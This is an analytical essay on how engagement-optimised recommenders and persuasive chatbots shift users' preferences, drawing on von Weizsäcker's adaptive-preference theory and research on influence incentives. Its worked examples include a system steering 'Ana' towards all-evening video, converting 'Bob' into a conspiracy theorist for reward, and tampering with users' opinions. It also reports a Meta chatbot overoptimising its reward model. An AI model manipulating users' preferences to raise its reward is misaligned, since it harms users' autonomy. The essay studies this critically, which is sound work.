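# Engagement-optimised systems that change what users want, and how such influence compares with seduction

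## Offers, preferences and systems that optimise for engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service, such as the posts in a social media feed or the films on a streaming service's home page. A conversational persuader is a chatbot that its developers have trained or instructed to move the user towards an opinion, a purchase or a habit, such as returning to the chatbot. Both adapt to a user over many interactions, and both work by suggestion, so the user can scroll past the post or close the chat. But what people watch and talk about affects what they come to want, and a user who accepts one suggestion after another may end up with tastes and habits they would have rejected at the start.

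### From signals to a ranked feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by specialists from universities, industry and civil society, divides a typical recommender system's work into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. Second, it uses a quick, rough method to pick candidates from what can be billions of items. Third, it ranks the candidates by scoring each one for this user at this moment. Fourth, it re-ranks them to serve other aims, such as variety.

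The ranking stage uses data called signals, which include the user's past clicks, viewing times and comments, settings, survey answers, location, time of day and sometimes a record of other websites the user has visited. A machine-learning model uses these signals to compute predictions, most of them probabilities that the user will do a particular thing with the item. The platform gives each kind of prediction a weight, and in the traditional design the item's score is the sum of the weighted predictions.

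The social network X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed, which follows this pattern closely:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

X's model estimates the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions, including clicking, watching a video, lingering on a post and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so posts that would probably provoke them rank lower. The main input is the user's history of likes, replies and shares. X's engineers have removed all the hand-designed measures of relevance and most of the hand-written rules, but some adjustments remain, such as one that lowers the scores of further posts by the same author.

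Recommendation systems rely heavily on behaviour because users produce so much of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. It also reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over one in twenty. At these rates, a feed is far from reliably predicting what a user will engage with. If it changes people, it probably does so by making many attempts and recording which ones worked.

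### Why engagement is the target

Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits. Platforms rank by it partly because they have nothing better to measure. A company may care about revenue, contented users or even civic life, but, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, an algorithm cannot use these goals to choose which post to show a particular person next, because nobody can trace the long-run effect of a single post. A click or a skipped video can be recorded within seconds. Platforms also rank by engagement because it makes money. More time on a platform funded by advertising means more advertisements sold and more data for targeting them, and Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward their product teams for short-term gains in use.

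The method works by the companies' own standards. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on public evidence. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over the next three months by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of engagement prediction, because the ordinary feeds also used many other ranking terms.

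Short-run engagement is a less reliable guide to whether users stay. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count viewing time as well. Clicks dropped at first, but more users kept coming back. Facebook withheld some of its quality filters from a random group of users, who were slightly more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Findings like these have led companies to reward their systems for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest now trains its recommenders on what follows a click, including how deeply the user engages later in the same session and whether the user takes up uses of the service outside their established interests. Pinterest's experiments showed gains in both engagement and retention. Rewarding new uses means rewarding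 a change in the user, though quite possibly a welcome one.

Whether engagement tracks what users want is a separate question. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues argue that ranking systems help produce it by giving authors a reason to write such posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Engagement can still be a sign of value. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a model in which an impulsive self drives much of a user's consumption while a reflective self holds the long-term values. Even in that model, some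 content behaves like junk food and some like salad, though it is hard to tell which is which from viewing figures.

### Conversational persuaders

A chatbot can generate several possible replies for its operator to rank, much as a platform ranks existing posts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this in experiments where 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model used only for scoring, to predict from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn the system produced at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

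This selection made openly available models more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points on average, and models that large companies had already tuned by only 0.6. Giving the system facts about the participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added 0.4 points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. These gains are smaller than popular accounts of tailored persuasion suggest. Even without a personal profile, however, the models were responding to whatever the participant had just typed, so the rest of the persuasion was not necessarily generic.

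Hackenburg and colleagues targeted opinions, whereas Meta targets engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Here the scoring happens mainly during training. One reward model learns from paid annotators which of two replies is more engaging. Others learn from real users' behaviour, for instance to predict whether the user will write again within ten minutes. The team uses these scores to choose training examples and to adjust the chat model, one reply at a time, then tests the new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and, for another version, about 19 per cent in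 how much they used them when they did.

The fifth of the eight versions was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure, but use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had led the model to produce replies whose scores no longer predicted users' behaviour. Meta's team now treats a rate above 65 per cent in these comparisons as a warning.

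### Offers, threats and advice

A personalised offer is an option that a system selects for a user based on data about them, and that the user is free to refuse. Advertisements in ChatGPT are a recent example. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it matches the advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. Users can dismiss them, and OpenAI says they do not influence the chatbot's answers. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

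A proposal is an offer if refusing it leaves a person where they would have been without it. It is a threat if refusing it leaves them worse off than if nobody had made it. Advice gives a person a reason or a fact that bears on the options they already have, and it succeeds by changing what they believe. It doesn't change those options or the consequences of refusing them. A single message can combine these. For example, a film at the top of a home page is an offer, and the line underneath it, "because you liked" some other film, is a small piece of advice.

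Whether something is an offer or a threat depends on the starting point it is compared with. A ChatGPT user loses nothing by dismissing one advertisement, but a user of the free version who opts out of all advertisements gets fewer free messages a day. That may look like a penalty for refusing to someone who remembers the free version before it carried advertising, but it is one more offer to someone whose alternative was a paid subscription. Similarly, an app that resets a long "streak" when the user skips a day takes away something of value, though the app created it.

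### Preferences and preference shifts

Someone who prefers reading to video wants an evening of reading more than an evening of video. A person's preference state is their ranking of options at a given time, including how strongly they prefer each to the next. It is more useful here to treat a preference as a state of mind that usually guides choice, though habit or impulse sometimes overrides it. Many economists have instead equated preferences with choices, so that whatever a person picks is by definition what they prefer. On that view, clicks would always reflect what users want, and it would be hard to make sense of people who engage with posts and then sincerely report that they would rather not have seen them.

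A preference shift is a change in preferences that is more than a correction of factual beliefs. Suppose someone starts a documentary thinking it is about her home town, finds that it is about another town of the same name, and goes back to her book. Her choice has changed, but only because she corrected a mistake about the film. If the same book bores her after a month of watching documentaries, although she has learned nothing new about it, her preferences have shifted.

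Much work on artificial intelligence leaves such shifts out. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that designers treat preferences as fixed targets to infer and then satisfy, although decades of research in psychology and economics show that preferences change with age, circumstance and use. They also distinguish several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, which can conflict. Any model that gives a person a single ranking, including the example below, omits the distinctions between these layers.

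*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this process simply. At each step *t*, the user's preferences are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, showing how much the user cares about each feature an item might have. An item *x* is described by a list of how much of each feature it contains, and its value to the user is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, *u*ₜ · *x*. The system shows a selection of items, the user chooses one, and the user's internal state, including preferences, then takes a new value. The system makes its next selection based on everything it has shown and everything the user has chosen.

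Carroll and colleagues observe that standard engagement measures place no independent value on the last part of this cycle. A system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. This indifference is weaker than an influence incentive, which is a feature of a system's objective that makes changing the user part of every best policy.

### Ana's evenings

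In a simple example, Ana has three possible evening habits: mostly reading (R), a mixture of reading and video (M), and video all evening (V). How much she values each depends on which she is used to, and she gets used to a habit after one evening. The video service measures engagement by how many hours she watches, and each habit gives a set number of hours.

| | R (mostly reading) | M (mixed) | V (video all evening) |
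|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings when used to R | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana's ratings when used to M | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana's ratings when used to V | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hours of viewing for the service | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each of the three rows of ratings is a preference state. Ana judges the coming evening by the row for the kind of evening she is used to, and how she spends that evening determines which row she will use tomorrow. She ranks the evenings in the same order whether she is used to M or V, with V first and R last. These are still different states, because she prefers V to M by one point when she is used to M and by two when she is used to V. A personalised offer gives her the option of a different kind of evening. If she refuses, she spends the evening as she is used to.

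The numbers are invented, and nobody's tastes change completely in a single night. A more serious problem is that ratings in different rows may not be comparable. Within a row, Ana rates all three evenings by the standard she holds at that time. Saying that she is better off with V when used to V, at 6, than with R when used to R, at 5, assumes that a point means the same in both states. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such a common scale exists, much as they dispute whether one person's satisfaction can be weighed against another's.

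Cases like Ana's raise three questions. First, how do such shifts in preference happen, and how do the order of the offers and the system's objective contribute to them? Second, do they differ from seduction, in which one person leads another to want something he or she was at first disinclined to want? Third, is Ana irrational if, being used to reading, she turns down a mixed evening she rates at 6 and stays with her current option, which she rates at 5, because of what the mixed evening would lead her to want next?

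## How a series of accepted offers can end where the user first refused to go

Suppose that on Monday Ana is used to reading, and the service offers her a whole evening of video. She rates it at 2 and her usual evening at 5, so she refuses. On Tuesday the service offers her a mixed evening, and the week continues like this:

| Evening | Used to | Offer | Rating of the offer and of her usual evening | Ana's choice | Hours of viewing |
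|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | R | V | 2 against 5 | refuses | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | R | M | 6 against 5 | accepts | 1.5 |
| Wednesday | M | V | 7 against 6 | accepts | 3 |
| Thursday | V | M | 4 against 6 | refuses | 3 |
| Friday | V | R | 3 against 6 | refuses | 3 |

By Wednesday Ana is watching six times as much as on Monday. Nobody has deceived or threatened her, and every evening she chose the option she rated higher at the time. Yet she has ended up with the evening she ranked last on Monday, and she no longer wants to go back. The outcome depends on the order of the offers. If the service had offered her only V, she would have refused it every night, because each refusal would have left her used to reading, with the same ratings as before.

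### Improvement sequences

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker began to study this pattern in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971). Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, the standard changes with the economy it is meant to judge. Von Weizsäcker wanted to know which kinds of preference change would leave the standard usable, and he gave his fullest answer in a long draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013).

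In his theory people choose between baskets of goods. Each basket induces the preferences a person would settle into by consuming it indefinitely. In the simplest version, which he calls the class-room model, people settle into those preferences after a single period, just as Ana gets used to a habit after one evening. An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the previous one, judging by the preferences the previous one induced. The series R, M, V is an improvement sequence for Ana, but R, V is not.

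Preferences are adaptive, in von Weizsäcker's sense, if getting used to an option never undoes the preference that led a person to choose it. Someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will, after moving, still prefer Paris. Writing u(y; x) for the rating that a person used to x gives to y, the definition is that for any two options x and y:

if u(y; x) > u(x; x), then u(y; y) > u(x; y)

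The same must hold when "at least as high as" replaces "higher than". The philosopher Jon Elster uses "adaptive preferences" more narrowly, for sour-grapes adaptation, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

Ana's table satisfies the definition. When she is used to R, she prefers M to R (6 against 5), and she still does once she is used to M (6 against 4). When she is used to M, she prefers V to M (7 against 6), and she still does once she is used to V (6 against 4). The definition requires nothing further for R and V, because she prefers R when used to R and V when used to V, so she never wants to move directly from one to the other.

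### Why adaptive preferences rule out circles

Von Weizsäcker's first theorem is that, under certain conditions, people with adaptive preferences cannot follow an improvement sequence back to its starting point. This is harder to prove than it may seem, because the definition concerns only two options at a time, while a sequence can wander through any number of them. But von Weizsäcker gives a short proof for a special case. Assume that ratings are comparable across preference states, and that people rate any option highest when they are used to it. Then for an improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂:

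u(x₀; x₀) < u(x₁; x₀) ≤ u(x₁; x₁) < u(x₂; x₁) ≤ u(x₂; x₂)

Each "<" stands for an accepted offer, and each "≤" stands for the person getting used to what they accepted. The rating of the current option rises with every accepted offer and never falls, so the person can't end up back at x₀, which would have its old rating.

Ana's numbers do not fit this proof as they stand, because she rates V at 7 when used to M but only at 6 when used to V. Adding one point to every rating in her bottom row preserves the order of the three evenings and the gaps between their ratings. The row becomes 4, 5, 7, and the chain for her path is 5 < 6 ≤ 6 < 7 ≤ 7.

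The general proof replaces the assumption of comparable ratings with conditions on preferences between baskets. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a basket does not overturn a clear preference, and people must always want more of every good. A regularity condition also limits how the preferences induced by different baskets can cross. With more than two goods, this condition includes the assumption that a person who can get from x to z through some third basket can also get there through a mixture of x and z.

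Without these conditions, adaptive preferences can lead in a circle. Suppose one number in Ana's original table were different, and she rated reading at 7 instead of 3 when used to V, perhaps because a night of video made her miss her books. Her preferences would still be adaptive, since she would now prefer R to V whether she was used to V or to R. But she would go from R to M, from M to V and from V back to R. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with the same rankings to show why he needs the extra conditions. Three separate evenings cannot satisfy them, because there are no options between them. Even goods that come in whole numbers are a problem, as he notes in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). For a short menu, then, it is safer to look for circles directly. In Ana's original table, she only wants to move from R to M and from M to V, so there is no circle.

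### A fixed ranking behind changing preferences

The second theorem goes in the opposite direction. If no improvement sequence is circular, there is a single ranking of baskets that does not depend on what the person is used to. Von Weizsäcker calls this ranking a quasi-utility function, written here as Q. Q(y) is greater than Q(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. For Ana, Q(R) < Q(M) < Q(V).

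Besides continuity and the desire for more, this theorem assumes that, at given prices and income, people eventually settle on the same basket whatever they were used to at first. Von Weizsäcker shows that if someone settles on y when x was also affordable, an improvement sequence leads from x to y. So if improvement sequences never go in circles, neither do these long-run choices, and by a standard theorem of economics a single utility function can represent them. Without circles, preferences must also be adaptive, because if a person preferred y when used to x, and x when used to y, those two steps would form a circle.

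The theory took decades to reach this form. The 1971 paper proved a result for two goods only, and Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gave a counterexample to that paper's conjecture about when a long-run utility function exists. The summary of von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) gives the finished result without its conditions: improvement sequences contain no circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

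An example with two goods shows the same process working gradually. Let the goods be video and reading, let *z* be the ratio in which a person consumes them, and let *p* be the price of video relative to reading. Habit enters through *w*, a running average of past values of *z*. Von Weizsäcker's demand function is

z = b × w^μ × p^(−1/γ)

where *b* is a constant, μ (between 0 and 1) measures the strength of habit, and γ governs how readily the person substitutes one good for the other at a given moment. Take his values, μ = ½ and γ = 2. If video becomes 2 per cent cheaper, the ratio rises by about 1 per cent at first. As the person gets used to this, it rises by another half a per cent, then a quarter, and so on, until it has gone up by about 2 per cent. Habit has doubled the response to the price cut. Anyone who measured only the immediate response would miss half the effect.

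Von Weizsäcker believes that preferences are adaptive almost everywhere, and he cites studies showing that people who bought more of something in the past tend to want more of it now. But he counts many things as support, including the cost of switching products and people's tendency to keep buying what they know is good. These explain why people keep buying the same things even when their preferences haven't changed. He deliberately sets causes aside because he thinks a free person's choice is legitimate whatever caused it. His evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people stick with what they have than for the claim that their tastes have changed.

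### Novelty and the money pump

A taste for novelty can make the definition fail. Suppose Ben tires of whatever he is used to, so he prefers video when he is used to reading and reading when he is used to video. Two accepted offers bring him back to where he began. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive and illustrates them with a man who sells his piano for €500. Once he has no piano, he values one at more than €700, so he buys a similar one for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. He welcomed every step and ends up with a piano and as much money as before, while the people he traded with have gained €200.

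Wanting variety is not enough to cause this. A person who eats meat one day and fish the next may like a varied diet, and von Weizsäcker handles such cases by treating a longer period, such as a week, as the unit of choice. If Ben likes to alternate between books and films, his preference for a mixed week may never change. He has a problem only if he keeps paying for a change that he will soon pay to reverse.

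Von Weizsäcker thinks anti-adaptive preferences would not last, because people would learn from their losses and natural selection would have worked against those who were so easily exploited. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that all preferences are adaptive. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that a similar argument, based on the predictability of human behaviour, considers only these two possibilities. A person could well be adaptive about cities and anti-adaptive about films.

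Ben's trouble resembles the money pump, a well-known argument about irrational preferences, but the money pump requires cyclical preferences rather than a preference shift. A person with cyclical preferences prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, all at the same time. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz uses Christmas tree ornaments to show how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. Three boxes each hold a red, a blue and a green ball, and the buyer can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they differ enough. Suppose the only difference he can see between the first two boxes is that the second has a nicer blue. Between the second and third, he sees only that the third has a nicer green, and between the third and first, only that the first has a nicer red. He will prefer the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. A dealer can then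 charge him a little for each exchange and, after three exchanges, hand him back the box he started with.

On the traditional view, this shows that cyclical preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz agrees that a persistent dealer can exploit people who have them, even those who foresee the exchanges, but he denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational.

Ana does not have cyclical preferences. Each row of her table is a list of numbers, and a ranking by number cannot be cyclical. Unlike Ben's, her preference shifts do not bring her back to where she started. The service could charge her a little for each of her two steps, but after that she stays put. The man with the ornaments can notice that he has the same box and less money, but Ana would find nothing like that if she looked back on Friday. She wanted both changes when she made them, and she is still glad of them.

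### Is the end better than the beginning?

By von Weizsäcker's standard, Ana's path is an improvement. He considers two baskets, each of which a person prefers once used to it. He suggests that if small improvements can lead from the first to the second but not back, the second is in a sense better. Small improvements can take Ana from R to V but not back.

He needs this indirect test because of what he calls the comparability problem. Ana's 6 for her usual evening now and her 5 on Monday may not be on the same scale, so it would be a mistake to conclude that she is better off. If adding a point to the whole bottom row doesn't change her preferences, neither does subtracting two, which would turn the 6 into a 4. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) traces this kind of mistake to confusing what people have preferences about with what causes their preferences.

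Broome's example simplifies a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. A person's utility on the second day is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the whisky drunk on each day and b₂ is the bread eaten on the second. The first day's whisky makes the person keener on whisky the next day. Yaari assumed that a change is good for a person if it raises their utility at one time and lowers it at no other. More whisky on the first day seems to pass this test on the second day, because it raises w₁w₂ + b₂. But dividing the formula by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which describes the same choices between whisky and bread on the second day, and now more whisky on the first day lowers the number. The person may have no view about how much they should have drunk the day before. Yaari avoided the error in later work.

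Von Weizsäcker compares ratings from different states in his short proof, but he judges whether a person is better off using an added assumption, the Improvement Axiom, rather than such comparisons. Under this axiom, people would rather follow an improvement sequence from a basket than keep that basket for ever, even though they know their preferences will change along the way, provided they do not expect to end up back at the start. He considers this a weak assumption that fits everyday life.

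The axiom is quite a strong assumption in Ana's case. Suppose that on Monday she had to choose between reading every evening and having one mixed evening followed by video every evening after that. According to the axiom, she would choose the second. But by her Monday ratings, that means one evening at 6 and all the rest at 2, instead of 5 every evening. She would choose it only if she were willing to judge her future evenings by her future preferences. Some people would be, especially if the change were learning to enjoy the piano. Others would want to avoid the change in their preferences itself.

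Vanberg makes a related objection. The axiom assumes that people have preferences between whole sequences of options, while the rest of the theory deals with preferences between options at a particular moment. He doubts that people have the preferences between sequences that von Weizsäcker needs. Alcohol and tobacco fit the definition of adaptive preferences well, but it is much less plausible that people would choose the whole course of acquiring the habit.

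Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify coercion. If V really is better for Ana than R, then her refusal on Monday was a mistake, and someone who wanted to help her would have been justified in forcing her to take V at once. That would be a strange result for a theory meant to defend individual freedom. If Ana's choices instead deserve respect simply because they are hers, there is no need to rank the evenings. Von Weizsäcker could answer that the axiom supports only the gradual path, which Ana accepts, and not the jump, which she refuses. But that would show only that she would agree to each step, not that she is better off at the end.

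The reasoning that justifies Ana's path also justifies much that people value. Von Weizsäcker praises entrepreneurs who foresee that customers will come to want a product they would have rejected beforehand, with Steve Jobs as his prime example. But he would consider advertising illegitimate if it kept people in the lower-ranked of two habits when they would otherwise have settled into the higher-ranked one. He thinks cigarette advertising might fail this test if an improvement sequence leads from smoking to quitting, though smokers may lack the willpower to follow it without help. Ana's video service would pass easily, because it led her to the highest-ranked evening.

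But V ranks above R only because the service could offer M, the mixed evening. Without M, Ana would prefer R when used to R and V when used to V. No improvement sequence would connect them, so neither would rank above the other under the theory, even though reading and video themselves would be unchanged. A reading app might likewise find another kind of evening that she would prefer to V and that would lead her on to R. If that were the only intermediate option available, R would rank above V. In von Weizsäcker's model every mixture of goods is available, so nobody controls the intermediate options, whereas on a video service the recommender system selects them.

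## Why a system rewarded for engagement comes to change its users

Ana's service can change her without a plan to do so. Suppose it picks whichever offer will get the most viewing that evening, without regard to later evenings. On the first evening it offers M, because Ana would still refuse V, and she watches for 1.5 hours. On the second it offers V, and she watches for 3 hours that evening and every evening after. Over ten evenings she watches for 1.5 + 9 × 3 = 28.5 hours, compared with 5 hours if she had gone on reading.

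Suppose that a mixed evening produced only 0.4 hours of viewing, because Ana watched one short film and then picked up a book. A service that maximises viewing time for tonight alone would never offer it, since Ana watches for half an hour if left alone, but one that maximises the total over two evenings would, since 0.4 + 3 is more than 0.5 + 0.5. Over ten evenings, it would get 27.4 hours instead of 5.

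A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps it considers when choosing an action. With the original numbers, a horizon of one evening is enough for the service to take Ana to V. In the second version, the offer slightly reduces her viewing on the first evening, and it increases her total viewing only because it changes her preferences.

### A model in which the user can change

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to model a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The rule that assigns rewards normally stays the same, so the model poorly represents people whose tastes change.

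Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule vary with the person. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the outside world can be in, A is the set of actions open to the system, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ would assign when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world will next be in s′ and the person in θ′, so a single action can change both the world and the person. In Ana's case, the three rows of her table correspond to the states in Θ, and the offers are the actions.

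Since people in different cognitive states can disagree about the same action, somebody has to decide whose evaluation counts. One answer is to let the person judge each step as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

where H is the planning horizon. It is one of eight objectives they compare. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise it, because a click records how the user responds in their present state of mind.

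Engagement is a doubtful measure of what users want, but a perfect measure would not remove the difficulty. Suppose Ana's service maximised the sum of her own ratings instead of her hours, taking each evening's rating from the row that applies that evening. Ten evenings of reading would score 50. A mixed evening followed by nine of video would score 6 + 7 + 8 × 6 = 61, and every plan that reaches 61 takes her off reading on the first evening. The sum also raises the comparability problem, because it adds points from different rows. If every rating in her bottom row were two points lower, the same plan would score only 45, and the service would do best to keep her on M until the last evening.

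Carroll and colleagues give a starker example. A person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts him in a more excitable state, in which he rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. He stays in that state only as long as the influence continues. Over ten steps, leaving him alone yields 50, while influencing him every time yields 180, from 0 for the first step and 20 for each of the other nine. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore keep influencing him, even though in both states he would rather be left alone.

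### What counts as an influence incentive

To say that a system influenced someone is to compare what happened with something else. Carroll and colleagues compare it with the no-system baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. In the model this means following a policy of inaction, π_noop, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Let ξ^θ stand for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every policy π* that is best by that objective,

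P(ξ^θ | π*) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The word "every" matters because if even one of the best policies left the person as they would have been anyway, the designers could choose that one and lose nothing.

This definition is broad because it ignores how the change comes about. It includes side effects, so it applies to Ana's service even when the service looks only one evening ahead. No policy that maximises her viewing on each of the ten evenings leaves her reading.

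Influencing users also includes keeping them as they are when they would otherwise have changed. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate this with personal assistants that have no engagement target. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and draws the user back towards it. When the assistant's pull is strong and society is changing, users can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances.

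### Why a longer horizon can make influence pay

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers if the system stops. At first, Bob rates the conspiracy content at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Once converted, he rates the content at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. Over H steps, showing him the content every time therefore gives a total real-time reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

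| Steps considered | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays from the third step. The original Bob's objection counts once, while the converted Bob's approval counts again at every later step.

One might object that −100 is not low enough. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should be lower the longer he would remain one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to protect his new outlook, so the original Bob would have to lower his again, and so on without end.

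A second example has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she has some energy. Many readers will approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, but no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two. An incentive to influence users is therefore a reason to look closely at a system, though the influence may turn out to be welcome.

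Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, and starts in θ₀. Only a particular action by the system can move the person to θ₁, there is no way back, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄ be the long-run average real-time reward per step. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

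for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. Here s₀ is the starting state of the world, s′ is its state just after the influence, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person.

The proof compares a one-off loss of reward with a continuing gain. The system may lose a lot of reward by moving the person to θ₁, but only once. After that it gets, on average, over ε more per step than the best it could have done otherwise, and over enough steps this exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can recover, or Ana, because she has three states, but the same reasoning applies to them. The system can get 100 a step from the converted Bob and 10 from the original one, and the service gets 3 hours an evening from V and half an hour from R.

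The theorem is about the best policy, which a real system may never find. If influence takes five steps to work, a system trained on three-step episodes will not learn to use it.

### Why a short horizon is not safe either

Systems that look only one step ahead can also go wrong, though these results seem to favour them and some researchers have recommended them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and every later response is worse. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because it ignores those later responses. A system with a longer horizon takes them into account and shows the news. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

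A longer horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. Suppose Ana's service could also offer a sensational programme that she would watch for two hours, but that would annoy her so much that she would cancel her subscription the next morning. With a horizon of one evening, the service offers this programme, because 2 hours is more than 1.5, and loses her as a subscriber. With a horizon of two evenings, it offers M and then V, so she avoids the sensational programme but ends up watching video all evening. Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off on a platform that lengthens its horizon to reduce clickbait, which also lets the system discover addictive patterns of use.

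The best policy can also switch more than once as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, influencing a person earns a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They also construct a case in which influence is best for every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect to meet such cases in practice.

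So no choice of horizon removes every influence incentive. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or raises reward only later, and a long one rules out influence that lowers reward later. But changing the horizon doesn't rule out influence that raises reward immediately and keeps raising it, as when Ana's mixed evening is worth 1.5 hours.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the number it maximised depended on later viewing. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records the results and retrains it on them, the system should eventually behave like one that plans ahead. In the version of Ana's example where a mixed evening yields 0.4 hours, the records would eventually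 show that people who accept M watch a great deal over the following week. A service that picked the offer with the highest predicted weekly viewing would then offer M without planning a sequence of offers.

The argument depends on accurate predictions and an otherwise stable audience. Real platforms have neither, and they also filter and reorder what their models select, so nobody knows how close they come to this result.

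### Recommenders tested on simulated users

The experiments below all use simulated users. These experiments can show whether a training method finds and uses an opportunity for influence that the researchers have built in, but not whether real people offer the same opportunity.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender influencing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. In their causal diagram of the recommendation process, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the system's reward. A system could learn to tamper wherever this path exists and influencing opinions would increase its reward. It tampers if, in some situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations had no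 effect on users.

If Ana's first offer of a mixed evening brings 1.5 hours of viewing, the service would make it even if her preferences could not change, because she watches for an extra hour that night. If it brings only 0.4 hours, the service would not make the offer unless her preferences could change.

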